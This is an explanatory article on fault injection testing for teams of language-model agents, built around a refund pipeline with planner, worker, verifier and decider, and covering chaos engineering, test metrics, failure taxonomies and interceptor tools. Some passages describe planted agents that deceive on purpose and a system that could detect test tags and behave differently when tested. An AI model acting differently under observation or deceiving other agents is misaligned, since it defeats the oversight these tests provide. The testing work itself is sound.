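# Fault injection testing for pipelines and teams of language-model agents

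## What fault injection is and what it assumes about the system under test

Fault injection is the practice of deliberately breaking part of a system, under controlled conditions, to test whether the rest still works. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues against waiting for faults to occur on their own, because many are rare, depend on exact timing, or are unsafe to reproduce on a live system. Early tools imitated hardware faults by altering the state of a processor and its memory. Later ones made disk operations fail, dropped and delayed network traffic, or cut the calls between the services that make up a large website. Since 2025, researchers have applied the method to teams of language-model agents. An agent is a program in which a large language model reads a task, chooses the next step, calls tools such as a database or a search engine, and writes messages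 to other agents.

Most of the vocabulary comes from distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network and appear to the user as one service. One machine can fail while the others keep running. Whether the user notices depends on safeguards that engineers built in advance, such as a time limit on waiting, a second attempt on another machine, or a sensible default answer. These safeguards rarely run in normal operation, so nobody knows whether they work until something triggers them.

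### Faults, failures and the ways a part can go wrong

A fault is something wrong in one part of a system, and a failure is when the whole system doesn't do its task. If the thermostat of a restaurant's fridge sticks, that is a fault. It leads to a failure if the kitchen has to close for the night, but not if the cook notices and moves the fish to another fridge so that dinner can go ahead. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference work by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines an intermediate term, "error", as the part of the system's state that could lead to a failure, which here is the warm fish. It adds that many errors never reach the user. Some engineers use "fault" and "failure" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful here because the purpose of a fault injection test is to learn which faults turn into failures.

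Faults differ in how much trouble they cause the rest of the system. In a crash fault, a part works correctly until it stops, and then does nothing. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, reserves the term "fail-stop" for crashes that the other parts can detect. An omission fault looks milder but is harder to notice. The part fails to send something it should, as when a waiter forgets to give the kitchen one order, but otherwise works correctly. In a timing fault, the part sends the right thing too early or too late.

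A component with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, including deceiving other components. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals camped around an enemy city who must agree by messenger on whether to attack, while some of them are traitors. The problem is hard largely because a traitor can send different messages to different generals, so two loyal generals who each act sensibly on what they have heard can end up doing opposite things. Byzantine faults don't require malice, and a broken component that sends conflicting readings to two computers has one too. A tester can study such faults in a team of agents by making one of them, called a planted agent, err or deceive on purpose.

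Faults also differ in how long they last. Lecture notes such as St. Olaf College's *Fault tolerance* divide them into transient faults, which happen once; intermittent faults, which come and go; and permanent faults, which last until someone repairs the part. A fault model lists the faults that a test covers and specifies where, how often and for how long each occurs. The injection point is the place where the tester introduces a fault.

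What a system ought to preserve while faults occur falls under two headings, which Lamport distinguished in 1977. A safety property rules out some specific bad thing; a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Gärtner, in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, illustrates both with the traffic lights at a road junction. Safety demands that no two of them show green at once, and liveness that every waiting car gets a green light in the end. Lights that stay red forever are perfectly safe and of no use to anyone. For a group that has to reach a decision, safety means that it never decides anything wrong, and liveness that it decides at some point. (Avižienis and colleagues use "safety" for something else, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings.)

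A quorum is the number of votes or replies that a system requires before it acts. Suppose nine club members each cast one vote for a restaurant, and the club books the first restaurant to get five votes. The order of the votes doesn't matter, because two restaurants cannot both reach five. If the quorum is four, two restaurants can both reach it, and the club books whichever gets there first. According to Schneider's general condition for this kind of vote counter, order doesn't matter when twice the quorum exceeds the number of voters.

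### The chaos engineering cycle

Netflix gave fault injection its best-known modern form. The computer scientist Jim Gray had advised keeping a computer service available by installing proven hardware and software and then leaving it alone. Netflix could not do this because its engineers changed code and settings on the live service hundreds of times a day. They wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that shut down randomly chosen virtual machines on the live service during working hours, when someone was around to respond. Engineers began to design routinely for the loss of a single machine. Netflix later ran a larger exercise, Chaos Kong, that simulated the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud, and built a tool called FIT (failure injection testing) that made chosen requests between services fail.

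*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017; published in *IEEE Software* in 2016) turned these habits into an experimental procedure. The procedure begins with the steady state, the measured normal behaviour that the system should keep during a fault. Netflix uses the number of viewers who successfully start a video each second. This number follows a regular daily pattern, so an engineer who knows the pattern can see when something is wrong. It also reflects what users experience, whereas processor load and database response times can worsen without any viewer noticing. Engineers watch these internal measurements during an experiment and may stop it early because of them, but they are not what the experiment tests. Basiri and colleagues chose to measure what users experience partly because nobody can write a complete specification of a system that size. They ask whether everything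 seems to be working properly, rather than whether the implementation matches a specification.

The tester then forms a hypothesis, normally that the steady state will survive a particular fault. For example, Netflix has a bookmarks service that records where a viewer stopped watching. If it breaks, films should start from the beginning, and the number of starts per second should stay about the same.

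Engineers then inject the fault and compare the system's behavior with and without it. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes Netflix's platform for doing this, using the example of a cluster of 180 servers that calls the bookmarks service. The platform creates two small copies of the cluster, with two servers each. It assigns a random 1% of users to the first copy, as a control group, and another 1% to the second. Requests from the second group carry a tag through the system that makes every call they trigger to the bookmarks service return an error. Because both groups run on small, newly created clusters, the injected fault is the main difference between them. The platform can also delay a call instead of returning an error. It tracks video starts in both groups second by second during the experiment and runs a statistical comparison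 at the end.

If the groups differ, something needs repair. In one experiment, the platform added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. Every thread that could have handled new requests was soon stuck waiting, so the service rejected further work and for a while returned its default answer to everyone. The engineers had set the time limit on that call far above the time it normally took, and they fixed the problem by shortening it. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, make repair a formal phase of the cycle, in which the system is changed and the same fault injected again until the hypothesis holds. They had language models carry out the whole cycle on ordinary web software. In one case, a small web server was configured not to restart after a crash, and the models found and corrected that setting in all five runs, at about 21 cents and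 11 minutes a run.

Chaos engineering prescribes doing all this in production, on the live service with real users. Basiri and colleagues argued in the original article that Netflix was too big to copy into a laboratory, and that even a complete copy would differ from the real service, for instance because simulated customers do not behave like real ones. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of how software teams use chaos engineering, found that its sources most often cover the steady state, the hypothesis and the choice of realistic events. Fewer discuss running experiments in production, which surprised the reviewers because it is one of the founding principles.

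An experiment on real customers can hurt them. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method last updated in March 2019, therefore includes a duty to minimise the "blast radius", the extent of the damage an experiment can do. The original article had no separate principle for this, though it already recommended confining a fault to a subset of users. Netflix's platform runs experiments only on weekdays between nine and five, stops one automatically when customers suffer too much, and limits concurrent experiments to a combined 5% of the traffic in any region. It runs no experiments while engineers are moving traffic out of a troubled region.

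An episode from the same platform shows how much depends on the fault model. FIT could produce only one type of error at each injection point. In one experiment, it made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's machines appeared in the directory where other services look up addresses. The service was as unavailable as in the experiment, but the fault model did not include this way of being unavailable.

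### From software agents to an agent pipeline

Computer scientists were injecting faults into agents well before language models. In *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, Ezekiel and Lomuscio (2009) modelled agents as small formal machines, each with a handful of possible states. In their example, a sender transmits a single bit over an unreliable channel and repeats it until the receiver acknowledges it. Their compiler rewrote the receiver so that it could acknowledge a bit that had never arrived. A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, then tested whether an acknowledgement still guaranteed that the receiver had the bit. The guarantee failed only when the fault was injected, and the protocol could not recover because the sender takes the first acknowledgement as final.

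Language-model agents read and write prose, and nobody can list all their possible states. In an agent pipeline, several agents work on one task and pass work to one another through messages, tools or shared files. For example, an online shop might use a pipeline to settle refund requests. A customer wants £80 back for a coat. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, and the courier's record shows that the coat arrived 41 days ago, so the pipeline should refuse the refund.

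Four agents deal with the request. The planner reads the customer's message and writes instructions to look up the delivery date, find the refund rule and compare the two. The worker follows them, using its tools to query the order database and search the shop's policy pages. It then writes up the delivery date, the rule and a provisional conclusion as evidence. The verifier checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The decider reads the verifier's report and pays or refuses the refund. Zhou and colleagues tested pipelines with this sequence of roles on web, software and office tasks.

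The older vocabulary applies fairly easily to the shop. Safety means that the pipeline never pays a refund that the rule excludes, and liveness means that every customer eventually gets an answer. A tester can inject a fault at a model call (the verifier's model returns nothing), at a tool call (the order database reports an error) or in a message between agents (the worker's evidence reaches the verifier without the delivery date). If no agent objects in the last case and the shop pays, that is a silent failure, a run that continues after a fault with no error signal and ends with the wrong result. The shop could use three verifiers and set a quorum of two. It could also change the topology, the pattern of who sends messages to whom, for example by sending the worker's evidence directly to the decider as well as through the verifier.

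A test of such a pipeline uses a clean run, with the same task and configuration but no fault, in place of a control group like Netflix's. Zhou and colleagues also pass their clean runs through the interception code, with an instruction to change nothing, so that the code itself cannot account for a difference in the results.

### Five assumptions

These tests and the designs they check rest on assumptions that distributed systems engineers rarely need to state to each other. Five of them matter for agent pipelines. A node is any server or agent that can be faulty on its own, and *f* is the largest number of faulty nodes that a system is designed to tolerate.

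1. A correct node follows a known program, so an engineer can define what counts as a deviation. For Schneider a component is faulty once its behaviour no longer agrees with its specification. The loyal generals of Lamport and colleagues do exactly what the algorithm tells them, and anyone who does something else is by definition a traitor. Applied to the refund pipeline, the assumption requires a statement, made before the test, of what a correct verifier does with a given piece of evidence.

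2. The same inputs in the same order give the same state. Schneider's method for surviving faults is to run copies of a service on separate machines, start them all in the same state and feed them all the same requests in the same order. Each copy's output depends on that sequence alone, and on neither the time nor anything else going on in the system. All correct copies therefore agree, and a copy that disagrees with them has a fault. The method needs 2*f* + 1 copies and a majority vote to survive *f* Byzantine ones, and only *f* + 1 if faulty copies do nothing worse than stop detectably. In the shop, two workers with the same instructions and the same database would have to hand over the same evidence.

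3. The receiver can recognise a damaged message as damaged. Computer networks attach a checksum to a message, a short number calculated from its contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the numbers differ. Timers do a similar job for messages that never come, and Lamport and colleagues make it an explicit condition of their basic solution that a general can detect a missing message. They also require that messages arrive as sent and that the receiver knows who sent them. Once the receiver has spotted the damage, it can ask for the message again or fall back on a default. The generals' default is to retreat.

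4. At most *f* nodes are faulty, and one cause does not take out more than *f*. The first half is a bound that the designer picks, usually from statistics on how often components break. Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, trace it in this explicit form to a model from 1967 in which processors test one another. Every guarantee about voting depends on it, including the result that agreement over unsigned messages takes at least 3*f* + 1 nodes. The second half concerns the common cause, a single fault that makes several nodes fail together. Schneider assumes that each fault affects at most one processor, and gives a physical reason: the machines are separate, with electrical isolation between them. Three verifiers with a quorum of two can outvote one bad verifier, provided that whatever spoiled the first has not spoiled a second.

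5. The system does not behave differently because someone is testing it. A comparison between a control group and an experimental group attributes the difference to the fault, which is sound only if the test brought in nothing else. At Netflix the requests in the experimental group carry a visible tag that names the fault. If a service read the tag and took special care with those requests, the experiment would measure the special care. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* does allow that systems behave differently in different environments and under different traffic, and its answer is to experiment on real traffic. That answer takes for granted that a service handling a real request has no way of telling, or no reason to care, that the request belongs to an experiment.

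## Defining normal operation and choosing the faults

Netflix could use video starts per second as its steady state because a film that starts is nearly always what the viewer wanted. A refund pipeline has no measure as convenient. Error counts and request times, which web services already record, can look normal while the shop pays refunds it should refuse.

### What counts as a good run

Error counts mislead even in ordinary services. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) looked for a general measure of success at Netflix and found that calls could still return the status code "200 OK" when the viewer saw an error. They switched to reports from viewers' devices, and counted a missing report as a failure because some faults also broke the reporting. Agents make the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of 8,335 failed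 runs with complete detection records were silent.

Latency is also a poor guide, because it doesn't track the quality of a run. An agent that asks for one more check makes a run slower but no worse, and a verifier that approves everything without reading it makes the run faster. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a range of multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that performance varied substantially from run to run. The pattern of which agents called which stayed stable, but the order of the calls did not.

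The tester therefore has to check the outcome itself, starting with the end state. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) judges a travel agent by whether the reservation record shows a confirmed booking for the right passenger, whatever the agent wrote about it. For the £80 coat, the payments ledger should show no refund and the order record should show a refusal.

A run can reach the correct end state by luck. A shop that refuses the coat refund without knowing the delivery date might also refuse one for a coat that arrived last week. In one run that Zhou and colleagues describe, the verifier accepted a message that arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the final answer still matched the expected one. They counted the run as a failure because the delivered evidence did not support the answer. In another of their experiments, every faulted run ended in success, but in 97.2% of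 them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

The third check is whether the pipeline changed anything it was supposed to leave alone. For example, after the worker retries following a timeout, the ledger may be right even though the customer got two contradictory emails or the order disappeared from the database. The tester can find such side effects by comparing the shop's records before and after the run, if they have listed in advance which changes the task allows.

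The shop's steady state is then the share of runs, on a fixed set of requests, that pass all of these checks. Error rates and latency are still reasons to stop an experiment early, as processor load is at Netflix.

### Three measures on one table

Suppose the shop runs each of five requests three times without a fault and three times with a fault that removes the delivery date from the worker's evidence. In this invented table, "yes" means the run passed every check.

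| Request | Clean 1 | Clean 2 | Clean 3 | Faulted 1 | Faulted 2 | Faulted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kettle | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Boots | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Lamp | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Tent | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Counting single runs, the pipeline succeeds in 12 of 15 clean runs (80%) and 6 of 15 faulted ones (40%).

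*Success over k runs* is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. With *k* = 3, the figure is 60% for clean runs and 20% for faulted runs. Only the coat, the kettle and the boots succeed in all three clean runs. If each clean run had an independent 80% chance of success, all three would succeed only 51% of the time (0.8³). The clean figure in the table is higher because the failures are concentrated in two difficult requests. Gupta, who uses this measure, had only two runs of each of 20 tasks per condition.

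Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) define the *robustness score* in *MAS-FIRE*, a fault injection framework for agent teams, as the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solves with one. They ran each task once to establish the baseline. In the first clean run, the shop solves four requests, and in the first faulted run it still solves two of them, for a score of 50%. The second and third pairs of runs each give 25%, so a score based on a single trial would depend on which runs the tester happened to make.

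Zhou and colleagues use *clean-conditional loss*, which pairs each faulted run with its matching clean run. The loss is the share of pairs with a successful clean run whose faulted run fails. The table has 12 such pairs, and the faulted run fails in eight, so the loss is 67%. With one pair per task, the loss is one minus the robustness score. Zhou and colleagues also exclude runs that ended before the fault could take effect, which were 318 of the 16,200 scheduled in their main experiment. Counting those runs would have made the pipelines look more robust than they are.

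Both measures include some failures that the fault did not cause. Comparing each successful clean run in the table with the other two clean runs of the same request gives 24 comparisons. The other run fails in four of them, a "loss" of 17% with no fault injected. This happens because the lamp and tent requests are unreliable even without a fault, so when only their successful runs are selected, some repeats will look worse. The measures also leave out the two pairs in which the clean run failed and the faulted one succeeded. A tester should report the overall drop in success rate from 80% to 40% alongside both measures, and compare clean runs with each other to learn how much loss chance alone produces.

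Older fault injection methods often didn't require testers to define normal operation. Testers compare a faulted run with a "golden run", a single fault-free execution, and treat every deviation as an effect of the fault. Winter (2023) warns that this comparison gives spurious results when the program is not deterministic. Language-model agents often produce different outputs for the same input even without a fault, so testers need repeated fault-free runs instead of a single golden run.

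### How many runs a test needs

Twenty-five runs give only a rough estimate of a pipeline's success rate. If about half of them succeed, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a rate estimated from a count, goes from about 32% to 68%. For an observed rate of one half, the interval extends *z*/(2√(*n* + *z*²)) on either side, where *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 25 runs, that is 18 percentage points.

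Detecting a difference takes many more. Suppose a fault lowers success from 80% to 70%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the fault does nothing. The usual approximation for two separate groups of runs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

in each group, or 580 runs for one fault at one injection point. Rare failures are expensive in another way. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A perfect record over 300 runs therefore bounds the rate below about 1%. For a shop with 10,000 refund requests a month, that still allows nearly a hundred wrong answers.

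Matching clean and faulted runs by using the same requests in both can reduce the number of runs needed. Hard requests tend to fail in both runs and easy ones succeed in both, so only pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about the fault's effect. Suppose only the faulted run fails in 12% of pairs and only the clean run fails in 2%, which again makes a drop of ten points. The test then needs 7.84 × (0.14 − 0.1²)/0.1², or about 100 pairs. If the requests were all equally hard, matching would not help, because 38% of pairs would disagree and the formula would again give 290. Matching cannot remove the random variation from the model's own sampling, which differs between the two runs of a pair.

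Repeating the same request many times has the opposite effect, because the runs are no longer independent evidence about requests in general. To estimate how many independent runs they are equivalent to, statisticians divide the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per request and *ρ* measures how alike runs of the same request are. If *ρ* is 0.5, running twelve requests 25 times each gives 300 runs but only about as much information as 23 independent ones, so the 1% bound no longer holds for the shop's next customer.

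Zhou and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole tasks. They draw tasks at random with replacement, keep all the runs of each one drawn, and recalculate the result. They do this 10,000 times to see how much the result varies. To compare two conditions, they take the difference for each task and flip its sign at random, which shows how often chance alone would give an average difference as large as the observed one. They also adjust for the number of comparisons. Otherwise, a tester who tries twelve harmless faults at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

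### Taking faults from records and standards

Each fault needs several hundred runs, so testers can't try every fault at every injection point and have to choose. Past failures are the natural place to start. The best-known catalogue of them is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Expert annotators derived its categories from 150 traces, the logs of complete runs. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks.

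MAST divides 14 failure modes into three groups. System design problems, such as repeated steps and lost conversation history, account for 44.2% of the recorded failures. Misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input or failing to ask for clarification, accounts for 32.3%. The remaining 23.5% are verification failures, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

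A MAST label describes what went wrong in a run, so to use it in a fault model, a tester must turn it into something they can switch on. This is easy for some labels. For "incorrect verification", the tester replaces the verifier's report with an approval, and for "loss of conversation history", the tester deletes the first half of what the worker has seen. "Ignored another agent's input" is harder because the tester can withhold a message but cannot directly make an agent disregard it.

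How often a behaviour appears in failed traces is also a weak guide to how much harm it does. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and, for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, found step repetition in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition seems to be part of how such agents explore a problem. A tester who injected repeated steps because they are common in failed runs might be injecting normal behaviour.

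A team can also build a catalogue from its own logs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how many failed traces this takes, using a set of 3,211 failed traces and 26 detailed labels. A sample of 50 traces contained every broad category and 80.8% of the detailed labels. A sample of 200 contained 91.9% of the detailed labels, and a sample of 2,000 contained 99.2%. Sycophancy and misread tool output were among the last labels to appear. A small sample gives a usable outline, but it will tend to miss the rare faults that fault injection is most useful for testing.

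Failure catalogues don't always transfer to other kinds of system. MAST came from teams with a shared workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that belong to different owners and hold private information. MAST's conversation resets, lost history and repeated steps had no counterpart among these agents, and other failures appeared that can occur only when agents have separate owners.

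For tools, the incident records are good enough to suggest how often each fault occurs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) calibrates its fault model to incidents from 1,774 software repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and lets each fault be permanent, transient or intermittent. This is probably the most realistic basis so far, but even with more data it would underrepresent silent failures, because incident reports include only what somebody noticed.

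Protocol standards help identify faults that nobody has recorded yet. A specification for a network connection has to define what happens when a message arrives late, twice or not at all, so it is in effect a list of things that can go wrong. Zhou and colleagues drew their faults from 31 standards, specifications and earlier studies. However, standards don't indicate how often these faults happen or which of them a particular pipeline would survive.

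### Taking faults from dependencies

A successful run of the pipeline can help testers choose which faults to inject. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) describes a method that starts from a successful run and works backwards to find what made it succeed. A system tolerates faults because it has more than one way to reach a good outcome, so the combinations of faults worth testing are those that block every way at once.

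Take the refund pipeline in the version where the worker's evidence goes to the decider directly as well as through the verifier. In a clean run, the decider correctly refuses the refund because it knows the delivery date. The date came by two routes, and four faults could interrupt them:

- *D*: the order database returns no date.
- *W*: the worker's message to the verifier gets lost.
- *R*: the verifier's report to the decider gets lost.
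- *C*: the direct copy from worker to decider gets lost.

Any of *D*, *W* or *R* blocks the route through the verifier, and *D* or *C* blocks the direct one. To stop the good outcome, the faults must satisfy

(*D* or *W* or *R*) and (*D* or *C*).

A solver, a program that searches for ways to make such a formula true, returns three minimal answers: *D* alone, *W* with *C*, and *R* with *C*. Of the 15 possible combinations of the four faults, these three are worth trying first.

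The tester injects *D*. The worker receives an error and looks up the courier's tracking page instead, and the pipeline still refuses the refund on proper evidence. The experiment shows that the tracking page is another source of the date, which the clean run didn't need, but it finds no bug. The tester labels the page's failure *K* and adds the two new routes to the formula, so *D* with *K* replaces *D* alone among the solutions. Next the tester injects *W* and *C* together. The verifier has no evidence to examine and reports no objection, so the decider pays the refund. This is a real failure, and the formula shows which two routes need repair. The tester repeats the cycle until they have tried every remaining solution.

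The original tool, Molly, found seven critical bugs in 14 fault-tolerant systems and certified that the other seven had none in executions up to a stated length. Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues later adapted the method for Netflix and tried it on the request that loads the application and the first list of films. Exhaustive testing would have taken about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. The adapted method covered the possible faults in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which occurred only with a combination of faults.

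Lineage-driven fault injection loses most of its correctness guarantee and some of its efficiency when applied to agents. The method has to rerun the same request under each new set of faults and get a comparable result. This was already difficult at Netflix, where services were always changing, so Alvaro and colleagues treated requests that used the same set of services as repeats of one another, and recorded a bug only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed. An agent pipeline needs a similar threshold and enough runs to apply it.

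The lineage is also less certain. A program's code determines which data it used, but an agent's log shows only which text was in the model's context. The decider may have relied on the verifier's report, on the customer's remark that the coat came "ages ago", or on a habit of refusing. If it refuses out of habit, it will still refuse under every fault in the formula, and a tester who checks only the end state will wrongly conclude that the pipeline has redundancy. Requiring supported evidence catches this. However, the formula covers only things that go missing, so the tester has to add by hand any faults in which a message arrives with false content.

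### Searching for behaviour nobody has tried

A clean run also provides no evidence about routes the system didn't take. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such routes with coverage-guided fuzzing, which repeatedly changes a program's inputs at random and favours changes that produce new behaviour. In one example, an application used four agents to produce a short video. Its settings prevented any agent from speaking twice in a row, so after making the video, the director agent couldn't take the extra turn it needed to end the job, and the team looped.

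FLARE needs a list of what the agents could do, so that it can identify new behaviour, and a specification, so that it can identify failures. Agent teams rarely come with either. Hui and colleagues note that the teams' intended behaviour is scattered across prompts, descriptions, code comments and configuration files. FLARE has a language model read the source code and record how the agents depend on each other, when the work should end, and what each task and tool call should do. It then varies the user's request, the descriptions of the agents' abilities and the order in which the agents start. One agent searches the logs for violations of the specification, and a second reviews its findings.

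On 16 open-source applications, FLARE covered 96.9% of the listed interactions between agents, against 87.4% for the baselines, and found 61 failures specific to agent teams, 56 of them previously unknown. The baselines found only crashes, between two and six. A language model drew up the list of behaviours, so the percentages leave out any it overlooked. Still, this is the most practical answer so far to the failure of the first assumption, that a correct node follows a known program. No specification exists beforehand, but a tester can reconstruct one, check it and then test the agents against it. FLARE varies inputs and settings and does not break parts, so it complements a fault list by showing in which states faults are worth injecting.

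### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

In older systems, an injected delay affects a program waiting for a reply in the same way as a real one. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, point out that whatever goes wrong in a service, its caller gets an error, a corrupted response or a delay. They consider the first two easy to cover by testing single components, and conjecture that injecting only delays, at the boundaries between components, would expose most bugs in fault handling.

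Corrupted responses become the hard case with agents, because a wrong message can be perfectly readable. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, missed deadlines for handing over evidence caused no silent failures, while messages with missing content caused most of them. A tester who injected only delays would have missed almost all of the silent failures.

Readable faults may also differ from real errors because of who writes them. Jia and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, write the false statements and unworkable plans they injected, and instructed it to keep the text plausible. Real errors of this kind come from the agents' own models, in the agents' own style, and the next agent may share the blind spots behind them. An injected error could therefore be easier or harder to notice than a real one. Software testers who plant small artificial mistakes in code, a practice known as mutation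 testing, can appeal to the "coupling" hypothesis that tests which catch simple mistakes also catch most complicated ones. Winter notes that fault injection has no established equivalent.

Zhou and colleagues list implausible faults as one threat to the validity of their study. They sensibly take faults from standards and earlier studies, and check in the trace that each one reached the agent in the intended form. A team with records of real incidents could also replay one as an injected fault and see whether the pipeline fails in the same way.

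The choice of faults matters even more when someone averages the results. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve types of tool fault, with ten cases each. The mean pass rate was 92% for faults in running the tool, 92% for security faults and about 48% for faults in data quality, for 77% overall. If each data-quality fault were split into two equally hard variants, the overall score would fall to 70% with no change in the agents. The ranking of the configurations also depends on which faults are included. The one built on Llama came last overall, with 77 of 120, but first on security faults, with 38 of 40, though only by a single case. In MAS-FIRE, the robustness score of one code-writing team, MetaGPT, ranged from 0% when the injected prompt told agents to trust each other blindly to above 93% for repeated or misdirected messages, so an average would reflect the choice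 of faults more than MetaGPT's robustness.

An average failure rate is meaningful when each fault is weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose database errors affect one refund request in 100 and the pipeline mishandles 5% of them, while missing dates affect one in 1,000 and the pipeline mishandles 80%. In a month with 10,000 requests, the first fault causes five wrong answers and the second causes eight. The unweighted failure rate is 42.5%, but only about 12% of the 110 requests that meet a fault go wrong. Alvaro and colleagues wanted to rank Netflix's experiments by likelihood, using manufacturers' statistics on how long hardware lasts. Nobody publishes such figures for a verifier that overlooks a missing date, so for now a tester does better to report each fault separately. Knowing how often faults occur would not help much with deliberate deception, since an attacker who knows the pipeline's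 scores will choose the fault it handles worst.

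## Breaking model calls and tool calls

An agent calls a language model, sending text and getting text back, and calls tools to look things up or take actions. Both kinds of call usually consist of a request and a reply sent over a network, so a tester can put a small program, called an interceptor, between the two ends and alter the messages without changing the agent's code.

### How an interceptor works

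Suppose the worker in the refund pipeline looks up when the coat arrived in the order database. MCP-Injector, the interceptor from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, handles the call in four steps.

1. It reads the name of the tool and the arguments. To the worker it looks like the database, and to the database it looks like the worker.
2. It decides whether to inject a fault, using the fault model, any fault still in progress from an earlier call, and a random number generator that starts from a fixed seed. The same seed and the same sequence of calls produce the same faults.
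3. It acts. To fake an error, it can reply without contacting the database at all. To fake a wrong date, it forwards the call, waits for the real answer and changes it.
4. It records what it did, so that the tester can later tell which runs met a fault.

*AgentCheck* adds a recording step. It first runs the agent normally and saves every tool response, then replays those responses in the faulted run with exactly one changed. This removes one source of noise, because changes in a database between runs can't alter the replayed responses. If the agent makes a call in the faulted run that it didn't make in the clean run, there is no saved response, so the call goes to the real tool.

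An interceptor for model calls works in much the same way. AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, modifies the HTTP client, the software most agents use to reach their model. The tester switches the fault on with one line of code and off with another. In a sample log, the model replies "The answer is 42." but the agent receives "[API ERROR] HTTP 500: Internal Server Error." instead.

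A real HTTP 500 (internal server error) would often never reach the agent, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's client libraries retry such errors by default, as Woo, Conde and Reviriego note in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026). An error injected as reply text skips those retries, so it tests whether the agent recognises an error message. To test the library's retries, a tester has to inject the fault lower down, as a failed request.

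### How long the fault lasts

AgentChaos can time faults in four ways. A single fault hits only the first matching call, like a network glitch. A burst hits the first three calls, an intermittent fault has a 30% chance of hitting each call, and a persistent fault hits every call, as an expired password would.

The timing of a fault largely determines whether retrying helps. Suppose the worker's program tries each database call up to three times. A single fault makes only one attempt fail, so almost any retry policy will look good in a test that uses only single faults. A burst makes all three attempts fail, even though a fourth would have worked. An intermittent fault with a 30% chance of hitting each attempt makes all three fail in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. No number of attempts overcomes a persistent fault, so the worker has to find another source for the date or report that it can't answer.

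Intermittent faults can also make a pipeline score worse simply because it makes more calls. Without retries, a pipeline that makes ten model calls has a 97% chance of meeting at least one intermittent fault (1 − 0.7¹⁰), whereas one that makes two calls has a 51% chance. Single faults and bursts always start at the first call, which belongs to the planner in the refund pipeline, so they don't test how the pipeline handles a fault that strikes the verifier.

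MCP-Injector's intermittent faults are less regular and probably more realistic. Once a fault begins, it stays active for a random number of calls, so failures cluster. An immediate retry is therefore likely to fail too, and waiting before retrying helps.

### Faults in model calls

AgentChaos has six basic fault types. The crash faults are a server error and a timeout. The omission faults are an empty reply and a reply cut off at 30% of its length. The value faults are garbled characters and a reply in the wrong format, such as a web page instead of structured data. Each fault can affect either the text of the model's reply or the part that requests a tool call. The six types, two targets and four timings give 48 configurations.

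Eight compound faults imitate particular incidents. One delays a reply and then returns an error, another replays the previous reply as if from a stale cache, and a third replaces a tool call's arguments with outdated values. Nine positional faults, which are injected at chosen points in the run, bring the total to 65.

Tan and colleagues tested five systems, four of them teams. AutoGen pairs a coding agent with one that runs the code. In MAD, agents debate an answer. EvoMAC divides a task among agents and revises the division as it goes. MapCoder is a pipeline of five agents that plan, write and debug a program in sequence. The fifth system, Mini-SE, is a single agent with tools. The code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, contains versions of all five rebuilt on Google's Agent Development Kit, so that differences between frameworks don't affect the comparison. The evaluation leaves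 out runs in which the fault never fired.

The measure is the drop in the share of problems solved at the first attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, MapCoder lost about 49 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, averaged over the fault configurations. The other three teams lost between 18 and 24 points. Mini-SE lost 0.9 points, but on SWE-bench Pro, a much harder benchmark. A system can't lose more points than it scores without faults, so Mini-SE's loss is hard to compare with the others.

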